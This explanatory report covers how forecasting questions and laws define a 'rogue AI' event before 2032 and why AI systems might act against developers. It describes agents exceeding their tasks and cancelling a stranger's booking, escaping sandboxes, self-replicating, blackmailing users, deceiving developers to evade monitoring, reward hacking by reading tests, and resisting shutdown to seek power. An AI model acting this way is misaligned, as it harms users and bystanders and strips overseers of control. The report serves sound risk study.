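# Rogue AI before 2032: what would count, how likely forecasters think it is, and how such a question can be settled

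## What does it mean to forecast a rogue AI?

"Rogue AI" is a loose term for an artificial intelligence system that acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it. Some researchers reserve the term for machines that could kill a large part of humanity, while newspapers apply it to a program that logs in to a computer without permission. Forecasting a rogue AI means putting a probability on such an event by a given date, which here is 31 December 2031. Two people who answer 5 per cent and 90 per cent may expect the same future and differ only in the event they have in mind, so forecasters need to define the term before giving a number.

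### AI agents and the people behind them

Most of the worry concerns AI agents, which carry out tasks rather than just answering questions as a chatbot does. In May 2026 the Associated Press Stylebook, a reference work for journalists, added an entry on the term, covering systems designed to act autonomously on behalf of a person or institution (Roush, 2026, *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*). The Week (2026) gives the example of a traveller who asks an agent for the cheapest flight to Delhi next Tuesday. The agent searches the sites, compares prices, fills in the card details and confirms the booking without the traveller approving any of these steps.

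A language model produces text, but it can use tools when other software runs some of that text as commands, such as opening a web page or sending a message. If it also has a memory, so that the result of one step feeds the next, it can work through a long task alone. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the news agency Anadolu, in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is 'rogue AI' really here?*, that the owner can take a shower or go to sleep in the meantime. How much damage an agent can do depends heavily on what its owners permit. The New Indian Express' *Rogue AI more about man than machine* distinguishes a program that drafts an email from one that may also send it.

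An agent usually involves three parties. The developer trains the underlying model. The operator builds the model into a product, connects it to tools and sets its permissions. The user gives the agent its task. For the flight to Delhi, these would be an AI laboratory, a travel website and the traveller, though one company can fill all three roles, as when a laboratory tests its own model. Tribune Online's *What Happens When Autonomous AI Agents Go Rogue?* adds the infrastructure provider as a fourth party and notes that it is legally unclear which of them is responsible for the damage.

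### Misalignment, misuse, malfunction and loss of control

An agent can do harm in several quite different ways, and the word "rogue" tends to swallow all of them.

*AI Alignment*, an article by a research director at Australia's science agency, CSIRO, describes a case from an Australian gym. A user asked an AI personal assistant to book classes. The agent found that the booking software did not enforce the limits it displayed to human visitors, and booked further ahead than the rules allowed. When the user asked to move up a waitlist, the agent cancelled a stranger's reservation, which nobody had told it to do. This is an example of misalignment, in which a system pursues something other than what its developer intended.

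In misuse, by contrast, the system does what a person wants, and the person wants something harmful, as when a swindler has a chatbot write letters to pensioners. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment written with guidance from over 100 experts, includes scams and fraud among its examples.

A system can malfunction without having any aim. If the travel agent's software misreads "next Tuesday" and buys a ticket for the wrong week, it has failed at the task but was not pursuing a different goal.

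Loss of control concerns what happens afterwards. Bengio and colleagues use the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition as the basis for planning emergency responses. No household example really meets it, but a small-scale version would be an email assistant that keeps sending messages after its owner closes the account, because copies of it run on machines that nobody can find.

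These categories overlap. Bengio and colleagues classify loss of control as a malfunction, along with ordinary unreliability and separate from malicious use. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that loss of control may be accidental or intentional, and that it could result from people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems. It also counts as loss of control cases in which people passively hand over control and no system resists them.

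Misalignment also differs from loss of control. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) call a system aligned to a party if it pursues the objectives that party intends to pursue. They argue that a system robustly aligned to its developer stays controllable, but that a misaligned one may also stay under control if the safeguards around it are good enough. In their definition, loss of control occurs once developers can no longer reliably predict or steer the system's behaviour. This is a lower bar than the international report's "impossible", so a forecaster using it would expect the event sooner.

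### Three meanings of "rogue"

The most demanding definition comes from *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a May 2023 blog post by Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who also chairs the international report. It defines a "potentially rogue AI" as an autonomous system that could behave in ways catastrophically harmful to a large fraction of humans. Because the definition describes a capacity, a system could meet it for years without hurting anybody. The definition also doesn't require disobedience. Bengio thought the fastest route to such a system was a person building one in order to destroy humanity, and that system would be following its instructions. The other route is misalignment, where a system given a harmless goal adopts a harmful subgoal while pursuing it.

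Alvin Ånestrand, who writes forecasts about AI, uses "rogue" in a more concrete sense. In his fictional scenario *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (Ånestrand, 2025), rogue AIs are systems that copy themselves from computer to computer without human oversight. People launched most of them with start-up money and orders to earn more, and many still send the proceeds to the people who launched them. He still classes them as rogue because they "operate beyond anyone's control". Some even have benevolent goals, such as helping as many people as possible.

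News stories define going rogue much more broadly. In *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity revive a long-running debate*, an Associated Press story that The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* also carried, Veiga (2026) writes that an agent goes rogue when it takes action beyond the task it was asked to perform. Under this definition, the agent need not cause harm or escape. The Week uses a slightly different test, based on what the agent's creators authorized rather than on the assigned task.

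Some writers would rather drop the word "rogue" altogether. Deven Desai, a law and ethics scholar at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues in Mapping Ignorance's *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026) that only humans go rogue. He says software pursues a fixed objective by any route left open to it, so its behavior should not be surprising if nobody specified the limits. He thinks headlines about rogue agents suggest that the companies could have done little about that behavior. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'* also objects to describing AI in human terms, and cites the Associated Press's warning to journalists that AI systems do not think, feel, want or understand.

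Desai has a good point about responsibility, but forecasters don't need to settle the dispute over inner life. They can define a rogue AI by what the system did and what its owners had allowed, without referring to its will. As Scientific American notes, agents need no independent agenda to cause damage. Desai's point about missing limits is harder to answer, because if the developer never ruled out an act, it is not obvious that the act was unauthorised.

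One way round this is to define a rogue AI event as one in which an AI system takes a consequential action that its developer and user did not authorise and would have stopped had they been watching. This definition excludes the swindler's chatbot, because its user wanted the letters, and Ånestrand's money-earning programs, as long as they keep to what their owners asked. It sets no minimum death toll. Its main weakness is that the best witness to what a developer would have stopped is the developer, who has a reputation to protect.

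### Six features on which definitions differ

Six features separate the three meanings, and most other definitions differ along the same lines.

| Feature | Bengio | Ånestrand | Veiga (press) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did anyone ask for the act? | Irrelevant; a person may have ordered the harm | Irrelevant; people launched most of the systems | Decisive; the act must go beyond the task |
| Aim or error? | Usually an aim, though the definition does not require one | Either | Either |
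| Test or world? | No act has to occur | Computers in the world | Either |
| Whose wishes did it defy? | Nobody's in particular; the threat is to humanity | Nobody's in particular; no one can direct it | Those of whoever set the task |
| How much harm? | Potential catastrophe | None required | None required |
| Was control regained? | Not part of the definition | No one has control while it runs | Irrelevant |

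Whether anyone asked for an act depends on how the request is interpreted. Uuk and colleagues borrow four kinds of control from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Under explicit control, a system follows the literal order. Under implicit control, it interprets the order with common sense, and under intention-based control, it works from a model of what the person wants. Under delegated control, it does what it believes people would approve of, without waiting for an order. By the standard of explicit control, the gym assistant did nothing wrong, because the user asked to move up the list and the assistant moved them up. It failed only by the standard of what the user presumably meant. A definition that says only "unauthorised" doesn't specify which standard applies.

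It can be hard to tell from outside whether an agent was pursuing an aim or made an error. An agent that deletes a folder, for example, may have misread a file name or may have been removing an obstacle. The agent's environment makes incidents harder still to interpret. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, audited 22 incident reports from January 2025 to September 2026. In 13 of them the agent continued where it could have stopped, and in 6 the task could not be completed within the permitted scope. In 20 of the 22, the environment let the out-of-scope action take effect. Somebody chose to write up each of these incidents, so the proportions are weak evidence of how often agents misbehave in general.

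It has also become harder to separate tests from real-world events. Developers usually test agents in a sandbox, a sealed-off imitation of real systems. But testers sometimes want to see the most an agent can do, and Scientific American describes an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute that deliberately gave agents internet access with the developers' cyber-safety filters switched off. Some runs went beyond the instructions even though the agents could have completed the task as intended. With internet access, an agent can affect real people even during a test. A definition of rogue AI that excludes tests would miss such a case, while one that includes every test would also count simulated break-ins with no outside victim.

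An act can defy the wishes of one party behind an agent while following those of another. An operator may forbid what a user requests, and a developer may forbid what an operator permits. None of the definitions above considers the wishes of outsiders, such as the stranger who lost a place at the gym.

Uuk and colleagues report a scheme by Stix and colleagues that sorts loss of control by severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how difficult the consequences are to interrupt. An event low on both is a "deviation", one with high severity but low persistence is "bounded" loss of control, and one high on both is "strict" loss of control. Persistence can be hard to judge by a deadline. If an agent escapes in December 2031 and engineers are still trying to find it on New Year's Eve, whether control was lost for good depends on what happens in 2032,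 after the question has closed.

### How a forecast works

A forecasting question is a question about the future with a deadline and written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer. "Will it rain in Paris on Saturday?" becomes a forecasting question when somebody adds that rain means at least one millimetre at a named weather station, according to the national weather service. The person or body that applies the criteria and declares yes or no is the resolver. No instrument measures rogue AI as a gauge measures rain, so a resolver would have to work from published accounts. Bouke found that incident reports and safety evaluations describe such events so differently that they are hard to compare.

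Forecasts come from three main kinds of source. One is a forecasting platform such as Metaculus, where members enter a probability and revise it as news arrives, and the site combines the entries into one figure. Once the question has an answer, the platform can score each member. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Lower scores are better. Someone who said 20 per cent scores (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it does not. Members get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe, because a person who believes the chance is q but states p can expect a score of (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest when p equals q.

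A play-money market such as Manifold produces its forecast through trading. A share pays one unit of play money if the answer is yes and nothing if it is no, so a price of 0.30 corresponds to a 30 per cent chance. A trader who thinks the chance is 50 per cent expects to gain by buying, which pushes the price up. The user who wrote the question often decides the answer, so the exact wording and that user's judgement matter a good deal.

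An expert panel works more like a survey. An organiser such as the Forecasting Research Institute, whose research Bengio and colleagues drew on for their scenarios, selects people for their expertise and asks them all the same questions. Some panels add superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their accuracy on earlier questions. The usual summary is the median, the answer with half the panel above it and half below. Panels can address questions too remote or vague for a market, but those questions may never be resolved in a way that shows who was right.

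Forecasters often break a hard question into conditional forecasts, which give the probability of one event if another happens. Bengio does this for rogue AI in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*. Statement A is that within ten years, without relevant changes in regulation, we will know how to build a superhuman system at a cost a midsize company could afford. Statement B is that, if A is true, somebody will intentionally instruct such a system to do something catastrophic. Statement C is that, if A is true, somebody will give such a system instructions that make it autonomous and dangerously misaligned. The probability of A and B together is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given A. B and C can both come true, so adding their probabilities would count some futures twice.

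Time needs similar care. Let h be the yearly hazard, the probability that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − h, and the chance of getting through n years is that figure multiplied by itself n times. The probability that the event happens at some point in those years is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − h)^n

As an illustration, if the hazard h were 6 per cent a year from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031, P would be 1 − 0.94⁵, or about 27 per cent. Adding 6 per cent five times gives 30 per cent, which is too high because it counts the event again in futures where it has already happened. The formula assumes that h is the same every year. If h rises as systems improve, each year needs its own value of 1 − h in the multiplication.

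Doubt about h also changes the answer. Someone who thinks the hazard is equally likely to be zero or 12 per cent should work out the probability for each case and average the results, which gives about 24 per cent, rather than calculate it once from the average hazard of 6 per cent.

All of this assumes that the event has not happened yet. As the press uses the word, agents had already gone rogue several times by the autumn of 2026, so a first case before 2032 is no longer in doubt. A forecaster using that definition can still estimate how many more cases there will be, or how bad the worst will get.

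## How have forecasting questions and laws defined the event?

No forecasting platform seems to have asked in those words whether a rogue AI will emerge before 2032. The nearest match is an entry in AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts*, a web page that collects median predictions from Metaculus and Manifold. The entry, "Rogue AI emerges before 2031", stood at 21 per cent on 26 June 2026, but the page shows no resolution criteria beside it. A Metaculus question about "a rogue Artificial Intelligence system", listed under *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*, was still waiting for a moderator's approval in December 2024.

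Other entries in the same timeline suggest what forecasters may have meant by "rogue AI" when they gave it a 21 per cent chance. Forecasters also gave a 21 per cent chance to AI causing over $100 million in damage through loss of control by December 2026. If a system that did this would count as a rogue AI, then a rogue AI before 2031 must be at least as likely, and the four extra years should make it a good deal more likely. So either the forecasters took "rogue AI" to mean something much worse, or different people answered the two questions and disagreed. The timeline also gives an 82 per cent chance of an AI copying itself across the internet like a virus before 2030. Many such systems would be rogue in Ånestrand's sense of the word.

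The remaining questions are narrower, and most come with rules. Many of the prices below date from 2025, before the incidents of 2026, so they are better evidence of how forecasters interpreted each question's wording than of the current odds.

### Malfunctions that kill people or cost a billion dollars

The question that matches this report's deadline is Metaculus' *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction*. To count, an event must cause at least 100 deaths or at least $1 billion of economic damage in 2021 dollars. Around January 2025, the median of 135 forecasters was 75 per cent and the mean was 64 per cent, which suggests that a minority gave very low numbers. By the autumn of 2025, the forecast had reached 80 per cent, with 141 forecasters.

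According to the forum post *Probability of AI caused disaster*, which compares predictions on Metaculus and Manifold, the event must "involve an AI system behaving unexpectedly". A disaster does not count if a human ordered the AI to cause it, or if it resulted from human negligence, such as failing to monitor the system properly.

A malfunction in this sense need not involve disobedience. If trading software misread a price feed and lost a bank $2 billion, that would probably count, though nobody would call the software rogue. The 80 per cent is therefore not a forecast of rogue AI. The negligence rule could also exclude some of the clearest cases of rogue AI. Suppose an agent escapes from a test because an engineer left a network connection open, and then shuts down a hospital system. The agent behaved unexpectedly, but a strict resolver could still answer no because the engineer was careless.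 The same reasoning could exclude almost any such disaster, since somebody could nearly always have monitored the system better.

A stricter Metaculus version of *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage. The death threshold is ten times higher than in the original and the damage threshold 200 times higher, so the requirement rises much more for a purely financial disaster. In December 2024 the forecast, from 36 people, was 25 per cent. *Probability of AI caused disaster* subtracts this from the easier question's 80 per cent at the time, and estimates a 55 per cent chance that the worst event falls between the two thresholds. By the autumn of 2025 the stricter question's forecast had risen to 40 per cent, and the same subtraction gives a 40 per cent chance of an event between the thresholds. Forecasters had apparently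 moved towards expecting something worse, though only 41 of them had answered the stricter question, so a few newcomers could have produced the change.

Money is also an awkward measure of harm. One reader of the post asked whether the fall in technology shares after the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek became popular, on the order of $1 trillion, would count as damage. The reply was that every question explicitly ruled this out except two on Manifold, whose creators probably had a more direct catastrophe in mind.

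Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* has nearly the same threshold but adds deaths and damage together, counting each death as $10 million. An accident with 50 deaths and $500 million of damage would reach Manifold's threshold but neither of Metaculus's. The Manifold question also requires a sufficiently advanced AI model, and excludes ordinary software bugs and simple tools such as text recognition. The harm must follow directly from what the AI decided, did or produced, and must be harm that would not otherwise have happened.

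The question's examples include the crash of an aircraft flown by an AI, which most people would call a malfunction, and a chatbot that persuades 100 people to kill themselves. The chatbot example fits poorly with the question's rule that damage from separate incidents can't be combined, because the deaths would presumably happen in different places over months.

Some questions require the resolver to judge what people believe caused the event. *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country*, by the Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), required the disaster to be "widely attributed" to an AI cyberattack before 2025. It resolved no, as nearly all forecasters expected. The title does not distinguish an attack an AI began by itself from one a government ordered.

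### Breaking into another computer

Questions about unauthorised access come closer to the definition of a rogue AI event, because they concern what an AI does and do not require any damage to follow. The best known is Metaculus question 16014, which covers reported access to "another computer system" before 2033. Manifold has a copy, *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access*, where the price was 88 per cent in April 2025.

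The background text explains "independently" as "without human guidance". It contrasts this with a 2018 attack on the company TaskRabbit, in which an AI directed a network of hijacked computers and a hacker gained access to data on over 3 million users. This was misuse because a person wanted the attack.

But an AI can be independent in choosing a target or only in working out how to reach it. If a criminal tells an agent to break into a bank's systems and the agent finds the way in alone, it chose only the method. If a tester gives an agent a hacking exercise and the agent leaves the exercise to enter a stranger's server, it chose that target itself, although the tester did ask for hacking. The title fits both cases about equally well. It also leaves unclear whether a second machine inside the same test counts as "another computer system", and whose permission matters if the tester and the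 machine's owner disagree.

"Reported" sets a low standard of evidence. A company's blog post about its own model is a report, and so is a newspaper story based on an unnamed employee. This makes the question easy to resolve as yes, but the answer also depends on what companies choose to publish.

A commenter on Manifold also noticed that the market closes by 2030, although its title runs to 2033. The explanation was that Metaculus had the same closing date. Nobody could change a forecast in 2031, even though an event that year would still count.

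The shorter Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported to have independently gained unauthorized access* (2024) asked about the period before 2025. It opened on 9 December 2024, closed the next day and resolved no. The 29 forecasters had given 5 per cent. That sounds low, but only 23 days of the year remained. If the question covered only those days, a 5 per cent chance every 23 days would come to

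1 − 0.95^(365/23) ≈ 56 per cent a year.

By comparison, the April 2025 forecast of 88 per cent by the end of 2032 implies a yearly risk of about 24 per cent, if the risk is constant over those seven and two-thirds years. The December forecasters probably did not think the risk was twice as high. Some may have allowed for an earlier event coming to light or for a generous resolver, and people tend to find it hard to tell 2 per cent from 5 per cent.

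In a third version, forecasters predict a date. In November 2025, 16 forecasters on Metaculus' *When will an AI gain unauthorized access to systems* (2025) had a median of 20 November 2028 for an AI gaining unauthorised access to systems "outside its designated environment". The middle half of their forecast ran from April 2027 to January 2031, so they gave about a 75 per cent chance of this happening by January 2031. The title replaces "another computer system" with the limits somebody set for the AI, which makes it clearer what the AI has to cross. But it omits "independently", so an agent that left its environment on a user's orders could count.

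Manifold's *Will an AI system autonomously access restricted high-risk systems or data* is the most carefully written access question, but among the least traded. It is based on text from the MIT AI Risk Initiative and runs until the end of 2045. To count, an AI deployed in the real world must act on its own initiative to enter a system whose owners restrict access because misuse could do serious harm. Examples include power-grid controls and files on dangerous pathogens. Giving somebody else new access also counts if the operators did not intend it.

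Under its instruction clause, an event can still count if the AI was given an order such as "improve our security", but not if it was told to "hack this lab's control system". This resolves much of the difficulty in defining "independently". The evidence must come from an official body, or from a major news organisation reporting an official body's findings. A government, an international organisation or news coverage citing one must also describe the event as a serious breach. Tests on simulated systems do not count unless an official body later treats them as genuine breaches.

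In December 2025 the price was 61 per cent, well below the looser question's 88 per cent, even though this question runs 13 years longer. We would expect a lower price if each extra requirement excludes some events. However, the market had only three traders, so the price could easily have reflected one person's opinion.

### "Rogue AI" incidents, scams and copies

Manifold's *By 2029, will there be a public "rogue AI" incident?* defines such an incident more broadly than most. It resolves yes if a major AI that nobody trained to cause harm "causes or attempts to cause significant harm", and this becomes public. "Major" means close to the state of the art. The market's creator can also use private information to resolve the question, if the law allows it. The market's probability was 89 per cent in July 2025.

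The creator reads "attempts" liberally, because many models have no plans in any meaningful sense. A language model that began telling people not to install security updates would count. The other examples are more dramatic:

- a computer assistant that installs hidden software to switch itself back on
- a chatbot whose output lets it run commands on the servers that host it
- a chatbot that blackmails users with what they told it, and is able to carry out the threat

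The question's creator explains that it is about models that develop harmful goals spontaneously. Occasional bad advice from ChatGPT would not count. Neither would a model that a student deliberately trained to break out of toy sandboxes, even if it then broke out of a commercial one, because the creator excludes models that are merely more capable than their trainers expected.

That explanation is hard to reconcile with the rest of the criteria. They require a harmful goal, but the security-update example could happen without any goal. The non-example is also puzzling if the student wanted the model to escape only from toys. Escaping from a commercial sandbox would then be a rogue AI event. The criteria also set no threshold for "significant harm", and "by 2029" can mean before 2029 begins or before it ends.

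Metaculus's series of questions on AI warning signs deals with these problems in more detail, and Manifold runs markets that resolve the same way. Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market on scams resolves yes if, before 2030, an AI deceives somebody out of at least $500 without being explicitly told to scam or do anything else illegal. It stood at 60 per cent in July 2025, with nine traders.

Here the resolver has to find that the AI apparently intended to deceive, judging it roughly as one would a human swindler, from its written reasoning or an unambiguous pattern of behaviour. Inventing a charity counts as a scam if the AI did it to get a donation, even if the money goes to somebody else, but not if the AI did it out of confusion. The incident must affect a real person and can't result from a safety test, though an accident inside an AI company can count if it wasn't part of such a test.

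The scam must also be the AI's own idea, though the user may have pushed hard for results. Under the rules, a prompt like "Go make me $1k as soon as possible, WHATEVER IT TAKES!" would not prevent a yes. This is less strict than the negligence rule in the malfunction question, where human carelessness can disqualify the event. It also goes slightly beyond the definition of a rogue AI event, since a user who writes "whatever it takes" might not have stopped the scam. The hardest part would be getting the evidence, because the model's written reasoning is usually on the computers of the company that runs it, and a victim sees only the messages.

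Manifold's *AI Warning Signs* market on self-replication resolves yes if an AI based on a large language model or similar system copies itself onto at least 50 devices before 2030. At least ten of the devices must belong to owners other than the one with the most devices, so 50 devices would not be enough if one company owned 41 of them. At least one copy must also run and make further copies, so 50 dormant files would not count. The market stood at 82 per cent in April 2025, and AI Digest showed the same figure in June 2026.

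Under the fine print, both accidents and deliberate releases count. A person may launch the system and even receive data from it, so long as it keeps spreading without further signals from an operator. This matches Ånestrand's use of "rogue", but a virus that does what its author wanted is misuse, not a rogue AI event. The 82 per cent price covers both releases by criminals and escapes, and nobody can tell from it how much is due to each.

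### A developer shuts the system down

A question can define the event by the developer's reaction rather than by the harm done. Manifold's *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down* reproduces a Forecasting Research Institute question that experts in a study had found informative about catastrophic risk. It asks whether credible sources will report by 2050 that developers tried to disable or destroy their own AI system after it displayed power-seeking behaviour. The system must have cost at least $5 million to develop, and the attempt counts even if a regulator forced it.

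The AI has to do at least one of the listed things autonomously. They include acquiring a large amount of computing power, opening or taking over a bank account or crypto wallet, manipulating people into acting for it, and hacking. The list also includes infiltrating infrastructure, seizing or interfering with weapons, spreading, and evading attempts to restrict it.

Relying on the developer's reaction is useful because that reaction is good evidence that the developer objected. But the title requires a shutdown "due to" power-seeking, while the criteria only require one "after" it. AI companies routinely retire old models. If a model tried to copy itself in a safety test and the company withdrew it two years later to save money, that could meet the criteria but would clearly not fit the title.

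"Autonomously" can also cover actions taken with permission. The question could therefore resolve yes if a company let an agent open a wallet to pay suppliers and later switched it off because of a billing error. But if a developer kept a disobedient system running because it was profitable, the question would not resolve yes, however badly the system behaved.

The market stood at 66 per cent in May 2025, with eight traders. If the yearly hazard stayed constant until 2050, the probability by the end of 2031 would be only about 25 per cent. The hazard is unlikely to stay constant, though, so this figure mostly shows how little can be inferred about 2032 from a forecast for 2050.

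### A million deaths or more

The most extreme questions are about catastrophe. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence* concerns at least one million deaths and offers a choice of dates. In February 2026 eight traders gave 3 per cent to the period before 2030, 7 per cent to 2030–2034 and 22 per cent to "never". If the 7 per cent is spread evenly over those five years, the chance before 2032 is about 6 per cent.

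The rules add up deaths from different AI systems if they happen within 365 days, although the title suggests one rogue system. A million deaths from thousands of unconnected failures would therefore count. The AI's actions must be unexpected and not reasonably predictable by its operators, and the rules exclude incidents where operators knew of the risks and ignored them. Read literally, these conditions could exclude the event most people have in mind. AI companies have published warnings about catastrophic misalignment for years, so if one of their systems killed a million people, it would be difficult to argue that they had not known of the risk.

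Forecasts for disasters of this size depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Probability of AI caused disaster* describes a Manifold question on a disaster before 2030 with at least one million deaths or $100 billion in damage "directly attributable to AI". It was at 32 per cent when the post appeared, and AI Digest listed a "massive catastrophe", apparently the same question, at 39 per cent in June 2026. The rogue AI question is at 3 per cent for the same period. Some of the gap is due to the questions having different traders, but the disaster question also covers misuse, war and purely financial damage.

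The post also covers a set of Manifold questions by the user Scrooge McDuck on AI disasters before 2029. In these, the AI must act maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement, and following the orders of an "authorized" human does not count. A thief who stole a system and ordered it to attack would not be authorised, so the exclusion would not apply even though the system did what it was told.

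Metaculus defines a global catastrophe as a fall of at least 10 per cent in the human population within five years. The median forecast is a 33 per cent chance of such a catastrophe this century and, if one happens, a 40 per cent chance that AI is the cause. One post multiplies these figures to get a 13.2 per cent chance of a catastrophe caused by AI. To count as caused by AI, the catastrophe must result "principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)". A war between armies that use AI weapons might meet that description even if every AI system obeyed its operators.

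### Incidents that companies must report

Reporting laws define similar events to establish when a company must notify the authorities. The company has to be able to apply the definition within days, whereas forecasters can wait years for a question to be resolved.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of frontier models (general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations). These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

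The act lists four kinds of incident. Two of them, loss of control of a frontier model and unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), count only if they result in death or bodily injury. The act does not define loss of control. A third kind is harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about. Such a risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight.

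The remaining kind of incident, which requires no injury, is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to bring it out, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk. This is closer to a rogue AI event than anything on the forecasting platforms, because the model acts against its own developer. Yet if an agent broke into a stranger's server, hurt nobody and hid nothing from its developer, the break-in would probably not be a critical safety incident, though it would satisfy question 16014.

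These reports would be ideal evidence for a resolver, but the public can't read them. The act exempts them from California's public records law, and from 2027 the Office of Emergency Services publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. A forecasting question could use the number of incidents in that summary, but a question that depends on the facts of a particular incident would be hard to settle.

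New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 used a broader term, "safety incident", which included a frontier model autonomously doing something other than what a user requested. An incident counted only if there was demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, which meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act much closer to California's wording. The original phrase is still useful to question writers because it describes the unauthorised act plainly, though it refers only to the user's request and not to what the developer or operator had forbidden.

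The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, treats loss of control as a risk that companies must assess. It describes this as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It names deception, self-replication and power-seeking among the possible sources of the risk, which can exist even if none of these has happened.

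Companies report "serious incidents", which the AI Act defines by their results, including a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The definition covers results that the AI caused directly or indirectly, whether it disobeyed, malfunctioned or followed a criminal's orders. The code also gives companies five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company. That provision is the closest to a rogue AI event, but it puts escape and theft of a model in the same category.

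### The wordings compared

A dash in the table means that the title and published summaries do not settle the point.

| Question or law | Act | Instruction clause | Harm threshold | Source required | Deadline | Latest probability found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Digest, rogue AI | "Rogue AI emerges" | – | – | – | Before 2031 | 21%, June 2026 |
| Metaculus, malfunction | AI behaves unexpectedly | No human orders or negligence | 100 deaths or $1 billion | – | Before 2032 | 80%, autumn 2025 |
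| Metaculus, larger malfunction | AI behaves unexpectedly | No human orders or negligence | 1,000 deaths or $200 billion | – | Before 2032 | 40%, autumn 2025 |
| Manifold, copy of question 16014 | Unauthorised access to another computer system | "Independently" | None | A report | Before 2033 | 88%, April 2025 |
| Metaculus, short version | The same | "Independently" | None | A report | Before 2025 | 5%, December 2024; resolved no |
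| Manifold, restricted systems | Access to high-risk systems or data | No explicit order to break in | Serious security breach | Official body, or major news citing one | End of 2045 | 61%, December 2025 |
| Manifold, "rogue AI" incident | Causes or attempts harm | Not trained to cause harm | "Significant", including attempts | Public, or known to the creator | By 2029 | 89%, July 2025 |
| Manifold, scam | Intentional deception for money or property | No explicit order to act illegally | $500 | Credible sources | Before 2030 | 60%, July 2025 |
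| Manifold, self-replication | Copies itself to 50 devices | Deliberate release allowed; no continued control | None | Credible sources | Before 2030 | 82%, June 2026 |
| Manifold, shutdown | Developer tries to disable it after power-seeking | "Autonomously" | None; system cost $5 million or more | Credible sources | By 2050 | 66%, May 2025 |
| Manifold, mass deaths | Unexpected and unpredictable action | AI not merely a tool; no ignored risks | 1 million deaths in 365 days | – | Choice of dates to 2100 | 3% before 2030, 10% before 2035, February 2026 |
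| California, SB 53 | Model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Not in a test designed to elicit it | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Developer's report to the state | None | None |
| EU, serious incident | AI directly or indirectly leads to harm | None | One death, or other serious harm | Company's report to authorities | None | None |

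## Why would an AI system act against its developers?

Most of these questions have an instruction clause, so the answer can depend on why an AI acted. Researchers describe four main ways an AI could come to do something its developer would have stopped. It may pursue a high score in ways nobody intended, gather power because power helps with whatever it is doing, behave well until it can gain by disobeying, or follow the orders of someone who wants it out of the developer's control. These can combine, and an outsider who sees only that an agent entered a stranger's server can't tell which of them caused it.

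### Reward hacking

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which software scores each attempt at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. They can rarely express exactly what they want as a formula, so they score something measurable that usually correlates with it. Training then strengthens any behaviour that raises the score, including shortcuts that leave the real task undone.

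The philosopher David Thorstad (2026) gives examples from simple systems in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. One agent was rewarded for keeping down the number of tomato plants that looked unwatered. It put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another system was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but its reward depended on how high the top of the red block was when it let go. It learned to stand the red block on end and let it fall.

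Suppose a company scores a coding agent by automated tests, and the agent finds that reading the tests is easier than writing good code. Reading them is cheating if they are in the agent's own folder, but the same shortcut becomes a rogue AI event if the agent breaks into a server it has no permission to enter to read them.

A system can also learn the wrong goal even when the score it is trained on is a good one. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys, but also learned to seek the keys themselves. In places with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

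Bengio worries about wireheading, an extreme form of reward hacking named after experiments in which an animal presses a lever to stimulate the pleasure centres of its brain until it starves. An AI that learned to control its own reward might do anything to keep the reward coming, and rules meant to protect people could become insignificant by comparison. The AI would also have a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

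If reward hacking caused an incident, investigators would expect to find a high score for unfinished work and records of the agent examining how it was scored. The behaviour should mostly stop once the developer closes the loophole. The agent would have no long-term plan, although it might still hide its cheating if it had lost points in training for getting caught.

### Power-seeking

An agent can seek power without valuing it for its own sake. Suppose it has some aim and can roughly predict the results of its actions. For many aims, more money, computing power or access would make success more likely, and being switched off would make success impossible. The agent will take these resources unless something else it cares about outweighs doing so.

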